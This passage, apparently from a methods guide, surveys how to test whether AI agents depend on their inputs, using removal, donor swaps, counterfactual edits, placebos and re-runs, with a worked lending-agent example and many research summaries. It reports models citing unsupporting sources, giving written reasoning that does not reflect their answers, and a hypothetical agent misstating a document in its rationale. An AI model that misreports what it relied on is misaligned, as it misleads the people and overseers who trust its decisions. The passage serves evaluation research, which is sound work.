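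Chen and colleagues conclude that the outcome-trained model largely ignores its evidence. That may be true, and it fits their finding that 31.8% of this model's claims had no citation or cited a source that didn't support them, compared with 4.7% for the model trained for faithfulness. But the ablation cannot rule out that the model read the evidence and could also have answered from memory. If a search result matches what the model has memorized, removing it won't change the answer, whether or not the model read it. To separate these cases, the tester would need evidence that contradicts the model's memory.

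Accuracy, like an approval rate, can hide changed answers, so the outcome-trained model may have changed many more than 5% of its answers.

In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (2026), Windisch, Koechli and colleagues asked three models whether each of 250 published cancer trials had met its main goal, removing some of the input at each stage. With the title and abstract, the models were right 96–97% of the time. With only the title, they were right 79–88% of the time, partly because some titles give the result. With only the DOI, the string of characters that identifies a published article, they were right 63–67% of the time.

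All three models got some information from the DOI. A model that learned nothing from it would answer "positive" equally often for trials that succeeded and trials that failed. GPT-5.2 gave that answer for 76% of the successes and 45% of the failures, Gemini 3 Flash for 55% and 25%, and Claude Opus 4.5 for 63% and 37%. Accuracy is a poor guide here. Always answering "positive" would have been right 58.4% of the time, and for two of the models the uncertainty interval around the DOI-only accuracy includes that figure.

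The models may have memorised the trials, or they may have learned that certain journals tend to publish successes, since a DOI can reveal the journal and year. Windisch and colleagues suggest swapping DOIs between trials, and inventing DOIs with the same publisher prefix and year, to help distinguish these explanations. Swapping two DOIs from the same journal and year should make a model's answers follow the DOIs if it has memorised individual trials, but should make no difference if it has learned only which journals tend to publish successes.

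The researchers also tested the identifier against the text by editing each abstract to report the opposite result. The models' answers matched the edited text 96–99% of the time. When the original DOI was added, agreement with the edited text was unchanged for GPT-5.2 and about one percentage point lower for the other two models. One point is two or three trials out of 250, and without re-runs of the same prompts, a difference that small could easily be chance. So a model can use the DOI to guess when it has nothing else, but the DOI has little or no influence alongside an abstract. In any keep-only test, an input's effect alone may be very different from its effect in the full file.

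### What a gap tells the model

Deleting a document removes its content, but it also shows the model that something is missing. *ProfBench* (2025) tested two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, on professional tasks with and without the documents the tasks relied on. Removing the documents lowered performance by 9.4–11.9% and often led the models to reply with a request for the missing figures, such as a property trust's income and total assets.

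A lending agent may respond to a missing input in the same way. The statement reader would refuse a loan if the file had no bank statement, because it could not verify the applicant's income. The attachment agent would refuse too. Both would get a high comprehensiveness score, because ablation measures the effect of the content and the presentation effect together.

The medical experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect of a gap can be. Accuracy fell further when the models were told that no relevant information had been found than when they received irrelevant search results, by 1.6 points for the outcome-trained model and 3.9 points for the model trained for faithfulness. Neither condition supplied the right evidence, so the extra loss may be a response to the message itself, but the results for other medical questions may also have been useful occasionally.

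Masking part of an image causes the same problem. When Huang and colleagues masked the region of an X-ray that human annotators had marked as relevant, the tool's score fell by 0.133. Masking a random region lowered it by 0.084, so more than half of the fall could have come from a blank patch anywhere in the image. They then masked the region the agent had used in each of 77 cases, and the agent's Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, rose from 0.441 to 0.470. They take this as confirmation that the region was integral to the agent's decisions, but they report no random-mask comparison for those cases, and a blank patch anywhere might have made the agent's predictions worse.

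Replacing the deleted text with other text of the same length reduces the problem, because the document keeps its place and the prompt does not get shorter. Van Dort and Heuss matched more than overall length in their study of how models cite. They gave a model either a short document containing the answer or a distractor made of factual sentences with the same structure, the same type of relation, and subjects and objects of similar length.

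Even a well-matched replacement can affect the model's decision if the model can detect that it is irrelevant. A donor swap avoids this by using a statement that looks like the applicant's own.

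## What does rewriting an input show?

A counterfactual edit tests whether the agent's decision depends on a particular fact. The tester keeps the applicant's own bank statement, changes the deciding fact so that the file supports a different decision, and checks whether the agent's decision changes as predicted. For the lending agent, the tester could cut the salary from £3,200 to £1,900, below the policy's £2,800 minimum, and expect a refusal. Substituting a donor's statement is less exact because it differs from the applicant's in many ways, so a changed decision shows only that something in the document mattered.

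As with a donor swap, a tester who changes the salary must also update the running balance and the income on the application form. Otherwise a careful agent may reasonably rely on the old salary and wrongly appear to have missed the change.

In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) carefully rewrite scientific papers to support a different answer to a question. They first collect the sentences that establish the answer and any others that depend on them. They then replace the answer with another of the same type, such as changing a gain of 4.2 points to 2.4, and update the collected sentences to match, leaving the rest of the paper unchanged. Software checks that nothing still supports the old answer, and people review every test pair before any model receives it.

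### Why the tester needs to know the right answer

Editing an input tests an agent only if the tester knows the correct decision for the edited file. If the applicant's credit report already rules out a loan, lowering the salary should not change the decision, and a careful agent would look as though it had ignored the statement.

A tester who knows the right answer can also detect agents that respond in the wrong direction. Suppose an agent approves with probability 0.05 when the salary is £3,200 and 0.96 when it is £1,900, perhaps because it mistakes income for debt. Squaring removes the sign, so its excess flip rate is (0.05 − 0.96)² = 83%, the same as the statement reader's for this pair.

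A better statistic here is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right, approving the original and refusing the edited file. This share is 0.96 × 0.95 = 91% for the statement reader, 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% for the backwards agent, and 0.96 × 0.04 = 4% for the postcode agent, which approves with probability 0.96 whatever the salary. An agent that ignores the statement and approves with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

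Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove that a model that answers from the question alone can match a careful reader on every original document. But they also prove that if each question comes with two documents that support different answers, a model that always gives the same answer to a question can be right at most half the time.

Unlike in lending, where the policy determines the right answer, in medicine somebody has to judge it. For *MamaBench* (2026), a test of diagnosis in maternal and child health, experts wrote each case and then changed as few details as possible to make a different diagnosis correct. A model shows "diagnostic fixation" if it diagnoses the original case correctly and gives the same diagnosis for the changed one.

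Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a hint inserted into a question can sway a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. A team led by Yanda Chen confirmed this for newer reasoning models in 2025. Lanham and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning itself to see whether the answer would change.

*RFEval* (2026) continues the second approach by giving models reasoning that argues for a wrong answer. A model that follows this reasoning will answer wrongly, so the "right answer" in such a test is the one the edited text supports, even if it is false. After controlling for differences between models and tasks, the researchers found no detectable link between a model's accuracy and how faithfully its answers followed its reasoning.

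### Four versions of a scientific paper

Xu, Zhao and colleagues used their edits to study on-policy distillation, a training method in which a small student model writes its own answers and a larger teacher model guides it token by token. They tested a 4-billion-parameter student on questions about natural language processing papers, using the original and four edited versions of each paper. One version paraphrased the evidence that settles the answer, one added irrelevant paragraphs, one removed the evidence, and one altered it to support a different answer.

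| Version of the paper | Correct response | Correct before distillation | Correct after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The original answer | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Paraphrased | The original answer | 48.7% | 51.9% |
| Emptied of the evidence | "Insufficient evidence" | 22.0% | 14.4% |
| Altered | The new answer | 44.5% | 39.2% |

They report only that most of the improvement remained with the padded version. Paraphrasing and padding are inert edits, so these results make it unlikely that the student did worse on altered papers merely because someone had changed the text.

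Distillation improved the student's performance on the original papers but made it worse at following altered evidence and at reporting that evidence was missing. Testing only on original papers would have missed this decline. Even before distillation, the student identified the evidence as insufficient in only 22% of the emptied papers, although it was instructed to abstain in such cases.

The researchers call it evidence bypass when a model answers correctly from the original paper and then repeats that answer for the altered one. Bypass rose from 20.1% to 35.8%. A model that never used the paper would score 100%, so the student still responded to most of the edits. It was most likely to keep an answer it had already favoured before training, when asked without the paper. After distillation, bypass was 17% for the quarter of questions where this preference was weakest and 49% for the quarter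 where it was strongest. An edit to a well-known fact is therefore a harder test than an edit to an obscure one.

Counting changed answers is not enough, as one of their attempted remedies shows. When they trained the student on altered papers as well as originals, bypass fell from 35.8% to 27.2%, but accuracy on altered papers also fell, from 39.2% to 38.5%. The student gave its old answer less often but did not give the new one more often. Adding a training objective that favours each paper's own answer over its partner's raised accuracy on altered papers to 42.7%, still below the 44.5% before distillation.

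### Reordering as a placebo

A counterfactual study can include its own placebo. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Rana Muhammad Usman tested whether reading one-sided posts changes an agent's advice about remote work. The agent read short posts and then chose an office-centred policy (scored 0), a hybrid one (1) or a remote-centred one (2). The effect is the average score after office-leaning posts minus the average after remote-leaning posts, so a negative number means the advice shifted in the direction the posts leaned.

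A small Llama model recommended remote work in all 50 runs when it read 40 remote-leaning posts and 10 neutral ones. When the 40 posts leaned toward office work instead, it recommended hybrid work in 34 of 50 runs, an effect of −0.68 (95% interval −0.80 to −0.54). As a placebo, Usman changed only the order of the posts, giving the model one balanced set of 50 with the office-leaning posts last in some runs and the remote-leaning posts last in others. The effect was −0.06 (−0.14 to 0). It should have been large if the model had simply followed whatever it read last.

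The reordering arm rules out only explanations that involve order. Neither arm was informative for a second model, from the Gemma family, because that model recommended hybrid work in all 300 runs.

Usman mainly wanted to find out whether a short audit can replace a long one. For each of the 18 pairings of three other model families with six decisions, Usman measured the effect of five mirrored documents and used it to predict the effect of 45 different ones. The two effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.855, and the predicted direction was right in 12 of the 13 pairings where the 45 documents moved the average by at least 0.20.

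However, a clean audit did not guarantee robustness. Of the nine combinations that moved by less than 0.20 with five documents, four moved by at least 0.20 with 45. The audit can also overstate how far an agent will move with more documents. One of OpenAI's Codex agents shifted its advice on where to hire by 0.45 after five documents but by only 0.05 after 45.

Usman predicts which way the agent's advice will shift in this study, but there is no correct advice to compare it with. An agent that moves towards office work after reading 40 arguments for it may be updating sensibly, and Usman does not claim otherwise. The result shows that the advice depends on which posts the agent reads, but not whether it should depend on them.

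*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) used a placebo to test whether a model's choice depends on the reason it gives for rejecting an alternative. Models chose among short profiles, then named one they had rejected and what its profile lacked. In one case, a model's stated reason for rejecting the film *The Hole in the Wall* was that its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model kept its original choice.

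In 387 such cases with three models and four options, the missing fact affected choices more than the irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two had an effect, the missing fact was the one that did about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence (95% interval 1.5 to 8.3). The difference was not significant for three other models, or for the original three with six options.

Rastogi's strongest result came from adding only the irrelevant placebo sentence. With six options, adding it to the rejected rival's profile attracted more choices than adding it to an option the model had never mentioned. A tester who added only the missing fact would have attributed every switch to its content, including switches that any added sentence would have caused.

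This test also can't predict whether an honest model would change its decision. A model may reject a film because it lacks a date and, once the date is added, reject it because the date is too early. A changed decision is evidence that the stated reason mattered, but a model that doesn't change its decision may still have been honest about its reason.

### Changing the law and keeping the facts

Sadhu and colleagues applied counterfactual edits to cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They kept the facts fixed and asked models whether the state had violated Article 8, on private and family life, and then whether it had violated Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. The models almost always named the article they were asked about, but across 30 cases per model, they changed their verdict only 31.0–58.6% of the time.

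An unchanged verdict is often correct here, because the facts may violate neither article. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also ran five models on cases where a positive verdict is correct under exactly one of the two authorities, so a perfect judge would change its verdict every time. The models changed theirs in 21.4–53.3% of the human rights cases and 33.3–66.7% of the US Supreme Court cases, where the authorities were areas of law. In a similar test on 10 to 12 contracts per model, they did so 50.0–66.7% of the time.

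These rates are low, but they don't measure only whether the model depends on the authority. If a model judges each question separately and is right with probability a, it will change its verdict when it gets both questions right or both wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². That is 68% for a model that is right 80% of the time, and 50% for one that guesses at random. A rate near 50% could come from a model that uses both articles but judges badly. Reporting how often both verdicts were right would help to distinguish poor judgment from ignoring the articles.

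Ordinary mistakes probably do not explain every result. Qwen3-8B was right about Article 8 in 88.9% of the cases it answered in the original sample. If it were equally accurate about both articles, it should have changed about 80% of its verdicts in the restricted sample, but it changed 48.1%. This comparison is rough because the two samples contain different cases.

The researchers also measured two baselines on the original human rights sample. Rewording the question changed 13.8–23.3% of verdicts, less than half the rate for changing the article. Replacing the article with a placeholder that has no legal standing changed 10.0–51.7%, and for two models it changed more verdicts than the real substitution. The researchers treat the placeholder as a measure of general instability, but a judge should find no violation of a law that does not exist. Half of the cases involved a real violation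 of the original article, so a perfect judge would change about half of its verdicts. Rewording the question is the better placebo because it leaves the right answer the same.

In a separate task, models had to pick the correct holding, the legal rule that a court relied on, from five options. Replacing the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" changed 0.0–21.7% of the choices. This is weak evidence that the models ignored the precedent, because the surrounding text may have contained everything they needed.

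Sadhu and colleagues also tested whether a model's verdict is fixed before its reasoning mentions the authority. They decoded the model's provisional verdict from its internal state at the end of each sentence of reasoning, and looked for the point after which the verdict never changed. For every model and every pair of authorities, this point came before the first mention of the authority in 0.0% of cases.

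The zero is weak reassurance because the test could hardly have given any other result. The prompt told models to name the authority, they usually did so in their opening sentence, and the first measurement came at the end of a sentence. A model that had already decided while reading the facts would also have scored zero. The researchers acknowledge that the result may be a floor effect of this kind.

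### Edits that leave the old answer correct

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tried to separate edits that matter from those that do not. They edited medical exam questions and, in other runs, the models' own reasoning. They call an edit to a question destructive if it changes the clinical evidence, for example by turning "acute" into "chronic", "reports" into "does not report", or a child into an elderly patient. A preserving edit adds an irrelevant fact, such as a cousin's recent trip abroad, or changes a time phrase.

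The 14 models changed their answers only slightly more often after destructive edits than after preserving ones. Averaged over the benchmarks and both kinds of editing, the difference was at most about 8 percentage points. A model that uses the evidence might be expected to show a larger difference.

But two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and agreed that, in 98.5% of them, the edit had not clearly made a different answer correct. The best response to most destructive edits was therefore to keep the original answer. Both a careful model and an inattentive one would do that, so the small difference in changed answers is not evidence of inattention.

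The researchers recognised this problem and instead checked whether the written reasoning reflected the edit. In 72.9% of destructive edits to age, sex, severity or negation, the models neither mentioned the new detail nor changed their answer. Some of these cases are plain misreadings. When an edited question asked about chronic mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B reasoned about acute mountain sickness and recommended the same drug as before. Others are harder to interpret, because a doctor who notices a patient's age may not mention it if the treatment is the same at any age. The researchers accept that a model may take a detail into account without restating it.

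The paper supports its conclusion by showing that corrupting the models' written reasoning changed accuracy by no more than 1.6 points for 11 of the 14 models. This suggests that the answers do not depend much on the written reasoning. It does not show whether they depend on the patient's details, because those were still in the question.

Pairs like those in *MamaBench*, where experts have confirmed that the diagnosis changes, would avoid this difficulty. Testers can also look for changes in a model's output that are too small to alter its diagnosis. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) reports results for five models on edits to 86 patient records. It counts a change as strong if the correct diagnosis moved in rank, or if its score or its lead over the alternatives moved by a set amount. Strong changes followed 5.6–32.1% of the edits, depending on the type of case. In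 cases involving skin symptoms, the edits often lowered the score of the leading alternative, which a tester who recorded only the final diagnosis would usually miss.

### When an agent is right to reject the edit

An agent that keeps its decision after an input is edited may have read the new evidence and rejected it, so an unchanged decision doesn't show that the agent ignored the input. A good loan officer, for example, should suspect a forgery when a statement contradicts the rest of the file.

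Agents sometimes reject bad evidence. *ToolGate* (2026) includes 309 cases in which an agent had the right answer to a question about an image and then received a wrong result from a tool. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). It correctly kept its answer in the other 266, but a tester who expected it to follow the tool would have recorded each of those as a failure. These agents could check the tool's result against the image, whereas an agent that has only a bank statement has nothing to check it against.

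Models that work from documents alone appear to be much less sceptical. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called MedCounterFact from 203 questions about whether one treatment works better than another, each with reports of clinical trials. They replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a poison, and kept the trial results. The nine models they tested could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain".

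The models seldom answered "uncertain", even when the trials reported medical benefits from heroin or mustard gas. When the models were prompted to be sceptical, replacing the treatment raised the average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points for every model. With trial reports about poisons, up to 80% of responses showed no awareness that anything was wrong. Some models explained the oddity away. One model, given a report of treatment with a SIM card, suggested that the term might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material.

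An unchanged answer means the opposite in this study of what it meant in the study of evidence bypass. Xu, Zhao and colleagues altered the findings, so a model that kept its answer had failed to follow the document. Mo and colleagues left the findings intact, so keeping the answer meant following a document that the model should perhaps have questioned. Someone who counted changed answers without knowing what each edit called for would confuse the two results.

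MedCounterFact does not prove that models believe whatever they read, because its questions are about what the supplied studies show, and a model can report accurately that a trial favoured mustard gas without endorsing it. Mo and colleagues do not say how models should respond in every such case. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) has a similar limit. When models turned structured data into sentences, false data lowered the sentences' faithfulness to the data by only 0.049 on a five-point scale, but the task required models only to describe the data, not to act on it.

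Together, these studies suggest that most unchanged decisions are unlikely to be justified rejections of the edit when the edited document is plausible and the agent cannot check it. A tester can make justified rejection even less likely by editing private facts that the model has no earlier belief about, such as an applicant's salary, and by updating every page that mentions them. The agent should also be able to refer a suspicious file to a person, and the tester should count referrals separately from approvals.

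When an agent still approves the loan after the edit, its rationale can help the tester work out why. An agent that distrusts the edited statement should explain its doubt. If it instead writes that the statement shows £3,200, when it now shows £1,900, it has misreported the document, and its rationale gives the tester no reason to think it had justified doubts.

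## Which method catches which kind of agent?

Removing an input, swapping it and rewriting it can lead to different verdicts on the same agent. The reason is easiest to see with agents whose decision rules are known. This constructed exercise uses invented probabilities, the four lending agents from the original example and the random agent. The statement reader bases its decision on whether the salary reaches £2,800, the postcode agent on the postcode, the attachment agent on whether the file contains any statement, and the credit-report agent on whether either the statement or the credit report is sound. The random agent approves 30% of the time, whatever the file contains.

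Every agent except the random one approves with probability 0.96 when the file satisfies the agent's rule and 0.05 when it doesn't. The original file satisfies all four rules because the salary is £3,200, the credit report is sound and the postcode is rich.

The tester tries five interventions: a null re-run, removal of the statement, a donor swap that lowers the salary to £1,900, a counterfactual edit that lowers it to the same figure, and an inert edit to the statement's small print.

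The table shows how often a run on the original file and a run on the altered file end in different decisions. For the statement reader under a donor swap, the rate is 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 91%.

| Agent | Null re-run | Removal | Donor swap | Counterfactual edit | Inert edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement reader | 8% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 8% |
| Postcode agent | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
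| Attachment agent | 8% | 91% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Credit-report agent | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Random agent | 42% | 42% | 42% | 42% | 42% |

The donor swap and the counterfactual edit give the same results here because none of these agents uses anything on the statement except the salary. An agent that looked for gambling payments might respond to a donor's statement but not to a change in the salary.

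### What each method misses

A tester who only removes the statement will mistake the attachment agent for a reader, but the donor swap tells them apart. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports very different results from removal and replacement in a real system. With no documents, a model answered 83.7% of questions correctly from memory. With three true but irrelevant passages, it answered none correctly in 147 runs, and every response stated that it lacked the information. The conditions differed slightly in their instructions, since the model couldn't be told to answer only from the documents when there were none. Still, either test alone could mislead a tester, because removal would suggest that the model didn't need documents and replacement would suggest that it couldn't answer without them.

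Without the null re-run, a tester could mistake the random agent for one that reads some of its statements. The excess flip rate prevents this mistake because it is zero for the random agent and 83% for the statement reader.

Khan and Bhuyan found an example of this mistake when they repeated a citation test devised by Wallat and colleagues. The test copies a few words from a model's answer into another passage and checks whether the model now cites that passage. In one version, the words were copied into a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited this passage somewhere in its answer 100% of the time without the copied words and 79–90% of the time with them. Without the first figure, the second would look like strong evidence that the copied words attracted the citation.

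The credit-report agent has the same results as the postcode agent in every column because the sound credit report makes the statement redundant. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination and compares it to two children whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. Files often contain such redundancy. In *One Fact, Many Places*, 59 of 157 selected facts also appeared elsewhere in the input.

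Inert edits are the least informative method when used alone. All five agents score zero once the tester subtracts the re-run rate, so the tester can't tell an agent that never opens the file from one that reads it carefully.

### The smallest set of arms

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, give a formal way to decide whether a set of tests is sufficient. Suppose that φ(π) is the property of an agent π that the tester cares about, and B(π) is the result of a behavioural test. The test must satisfy

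φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂) ⇒ B(π₁) ≠ B(π₂),

so that agents with different properties always get different results. In the lending exercise, φ is the decision rule and B is the list of approval rates on the tester's files. The five interventions do not meet this condition, because they cannot separate the postcode agent from the credit-report agent.

The tester needs a file that changes both sources at once, combining the donor's low-salary statement with a bad credit report. The credit-report agent refuses this joint file, but the postcode agent still approves it.

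At least two altered files are necessary. On any one file, the four agents with rules have only two possible approval rates, 0.96 and 0.05, so at least two of the agents must match. Two files allow four combinations, which is just enough if every agent produces a different one. The file without a statement and the joint file achieve this:

- The statement reader refuses both.
- The attachment agent refuses the file without a statement and approves the joint file.
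- The credit-report agent approves the file without a statement and refuses the joint file.
- The postcode agent approves both.

The random agent approves each file 30% of the time. If the tester ran each file only once, this agent would refuse both files 49% of the time and look like the statement reader, so the tester has to run each file repeatedly to recognise it. These repeated runs also serve as null re-runs, so the smallest sufficient set is two altered files, each run several times.

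This set works only by elimination, and a real tester can't assume that the agent is one of these five. An agent that checks whether a statement is attached and then decides from the credit report alone would refuse both files, like the statement reader, without ever using the salary. The donor swap on its own shows that this agent ignores the salary, because the agent approves that file. A tester who doesn't know the possible rules should use four files: the original, the file without a statement, the donor swap and the joint file. The five-arm protocol includes all of these except the joint file.

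Building the joint file also requires the tester to suspect the credit report. If the file contains many documents, testing every combination is impractical. Mueller recommends adding causes as well as removing them, which suggests an approach that needs fewer tests. The tester makes all the financial evidence bad, then restores one document at a time. If the agent refuses the bad file but approves it once the sound statement is restored, the statement is sufficient for approval. This takes only one more file than there are documents, but it misses agents that require two sound documents together.

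### What each method needs and costs

| Method | What the tester needs | What it estimates | Altered files per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null re-run | A way to repeat the run exactly | Changes due to chance | None |
| Removal | Control over every route to the input | The effect of content and presence together | One per input or set of inputs |
| Donor swap | The same control, and a pool of donors | The effect of content when some statement is present | One per donor |
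| Counterfactual edit | The same control, and the right decision for the edited file | The effect of one fact, and whether it is in the right direction | One per fact |
| Inert edit | The same control, and an edit that everyone accepts as irrelevant | The effect of wording or order | One per edit |

If the applicant uploads the statement, the tester can alter it before the agent starts. If the agent fetches it from a database, the tester needs access to the harness, the software that runs the agent's tool calls and returns the results.

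A counterfactual edit has the strictest requirement, because the tester must know what the agent should decide afterwards. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) edits an intermediate result in a model's work and uses a fixed program to compute the decision that should follow. It notes that a decision can agree with the model's own intermediate result without depending on it, since the model may have reached the same answer by a shortcut. A lender with an explicit policy could write a similar program. A donor swap doesn't need such a program if the tester only wants to know whether decisions change, but choosing donors from the other side of the threshold requires knowing where the threshold is.

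In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) compared edits with removal on the same claims. They took answers containing a value, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They then replaced that value throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They classed a claim as coming from the passages if the model reported the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. Across six models, 1.2–15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory.

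They then checked how well other methods could tell the two groups apart, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. ContextCite, which used 64 random removals per claim, scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on. These results show that edits and removal measure different things, and that more removals won't necessarily bring the two into agreement. They don't prove that edits are more accurate, because the labels came from the edits.

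The edits also have to be thorough and plausible. When Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but forgot to change their titles, the measured rate of answers from memory roughly doubled. For one model, the rate also rose from 4.6% when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years to 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The lender's tester should therefore choose a low salary that is believable for the applicant's job.

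The number of runs depends mainly on the number of files. Sarfati and colleagues needed one altered prompt for every news article, plus one with no articles. Testing each of the lender's four files three times takes 12 runs per case. An agent run can involve many model calls. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026), 900 runs of tool-using agents required about 7,600 calls. At that rate, the lender would need about 100 calls per case.

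### Can inputs and outputs show that an agent used a source?

Van Dort and Heuss object to judging citations from inputs and outputs, and their objection applies to all of these methods. They looked inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to find out what makes it add a citation.

They gave the model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with a distractor of matching structure. They then used activation patching, which copies the model's internal activity at one point from one run into the other. To measure the effect, they compared how strongly the model favoured an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop, which ends the sentence. If L is the difference between the two scores, the effect of a patch is

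(L_patched − L_corrupted) / (L_clean − L_corrupted)

where "clean" is the run with the relevant document and "corrupted" is the run with the distractor. A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the tendency to cite, and 0 means that it had no effect.

Many components contributed to the citation, and disrupting one often prevented it, while restoring one rarely produced it. Early in its processing, the model seemed to mark whether the subject of the question also appeared in the document. Patching the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. The model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model's citations rely heavily on shallow cues such as matching names. Strengthening the identified components by 20% restored more than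 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers.

This is good evidence that a citation can be a poor guide to how the model produced its answer. But the lender wants to know what the decision depends on, and the experiment explains why the model cites. Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they did not map the components that produce the answer, so they cannot say whether those overlap with the ones that produce the citation. They also studied only one fairly small model, with one document at a time.

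Their objection is right about any single run, but a behavioural test compares runs. If the decisions reliably follow the salary, no internal analysis could show that the statement had no influence. Behavioural tests can also detect shallow citing. Khan and Bhuyan copied four words of a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited. The citation moved to that passage for 3–15% of claims, depending on the dataset, even though the original source was still there. They admit that some of these citations may be reasonable, because the altered passage contains words from the claim.

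Behavioural tests don't show how the agent reached its decision on the original file. When both documents were sound, the credit-report agent might have relied on the statement, the credit report or both. The joint file shows that it needs at least one of them, but not which it used in the original run. Altering the file can also change how the model works. Mueller describes components in language models that take over only when another is disabled, so a run without the statement may use components that the original run did not. Wallat and colleagues concede a similar point about their citation test, which assumes that inserting irrelevant text doesn't change where the model gets its answer.

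Internal analysis could help with these questions, but current methods have not answered them. Activation patching usually changes one component at a time. Mueller points out that it can therefore miss redundant causes, just as removing one document can. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity with and without a passage. They could often tell whether the passage was likely to have been in the training data, but they state that this doesn't certify which source an individual answer used. Abbas and colleagues faced the same difficulty with signals based on the probabilities a model gives to its next words. Their best signal mostly detected what the model knew, which was a weak guide to what it used. One model could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passage for 191 of those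 220.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested internal tools on 720 small models they had trained to make yes-or-no decisions from ten labelled fields. Each model followed a hidden rule that the researchers knew. An auditor, itself a language model, saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the models had not been trained to explain themselves, the auditor was right 75.0% of the time from the examples alone and 79.7% with the best internal tool, which estimates how much each field contributes to the output. Most of the other internal tools gave no reliable improvement. However, the ten examples were chosen at random. A tester who changed one field at a time would probably learn more from ten runs, so the study doesn't show that internal tools would add anything to a well-designed behavioural test.

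Cherep and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, with behavioural tests used to find a pattern and internal analysis used to investigate what produces it. The lender would therefore start with the four files. The model is unlikely to know an applicant's salary already, so the main alternative to the statement is other evidence in the file, which the tester can change. If the agent accepts either document, the lender will already know that a bad statement alone would not have stopped the loan. Internal analysis might eventually show which document the agent used.

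## How is the test run when an agent acts over many steps?

Many agents fetch documents one at a time, and each document can change what they look for next. Suppose the lending agent fetches the applicant's bank statement, sees a salary of £3,200, and approves the loan. If the tester substitutes a statement showing £1,900, the agent may look for other income. It might open the tax return, find £1,500 a month in rental income, and approve the loan because the total is still above £2,800. The decision is the same in both runs, even though the agent read the statement and acted on it.

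Runs can diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) took away the first action a web-browsing agent had chosen and ran the agent again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time, and the pages reached in the two runs shared only about half their words. Comparing such runs step by step makes little sense, so the tester should compare their final decisions.

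### Two effects of one tool result

Let s be the agent's situation just before a tool result arrives, E the result, M everything that follows it (further searches, their results and the agent's notes), and Y the final decision, with 1 for approval. The total effect of replacing result e with e′ is

P(Y = 1 | s, do(E = e)) − P(Y = 1 | s, do(E = e′)),

where the agent is free to act differently after each result. The effect with later steps held fixed is

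P(Y = 1 | s, do(E = e, M = m)) − P(Y = 1 | s, do(E = e′, M = m)),

where m is the sequence of later steps from a recorded run.

In the example, the total effect is close to zero. With later steps fixed, the agent never opens the tax return, so the lower salary leads to a refusal and the effect is large. The total effect can also be the larger of the two. Suppose the real statement shows payments to an undeclared lender, so the agent checks with that lender, finds arrears and refuses the loan. Given a donor statement without those payments, the agent would approve the loan if it redid the later steps, but it still refuses if the tester keeps them fixed, because the arrears stay in the file.

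Dependence, as defined for a single decision, is the total effect of the statement, because the definition lets the agent's later notes change with the statement. This is usually what the lender wants to know. The effect with later steps fixed helps explain how the statement mattered, but it is harder to interpret because the recorded notes may contradict the new statement, for instance by quoting the £3,200 salary.

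Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, illustrates the problem with a small artificial chain. A retrieval returns 0 or 1, a later tool call copies that value with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise, and the outcome is the average of the two. Suppose both values are 1. Changing the retrieval to 0 lowers the outcome from 1 to 0.5 if the tool call stays at 1, and to 0 if the tool call copies the new value. But after a retrieval of 0, the tool call would return 1 only 10% of the time, so the 0.5 comes from a run that would rarely happen. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how plausible the steps held fixed are after the change.

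A total effect of zero can also result from two effects that cancel. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval. If it still does so after the retrieval changes from 1 to 0, the tool call changes from 0 to 1 and the outcome stays at 0.5.

### Branching from a saved state

To measure the total effect, the tester saves the agent's state before the tool result arrives and starts several continuations from it.

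1. Run the agent until it requests the bank statement, then pause. Save the conversation, the files and databases the agent can reach, and any settings that control randomness. This state contains no notes about the salary, because the agent has not seen it yet.

2. Create real, placebo and null re-run branches, using the same statements as in the protocol for single decisions.

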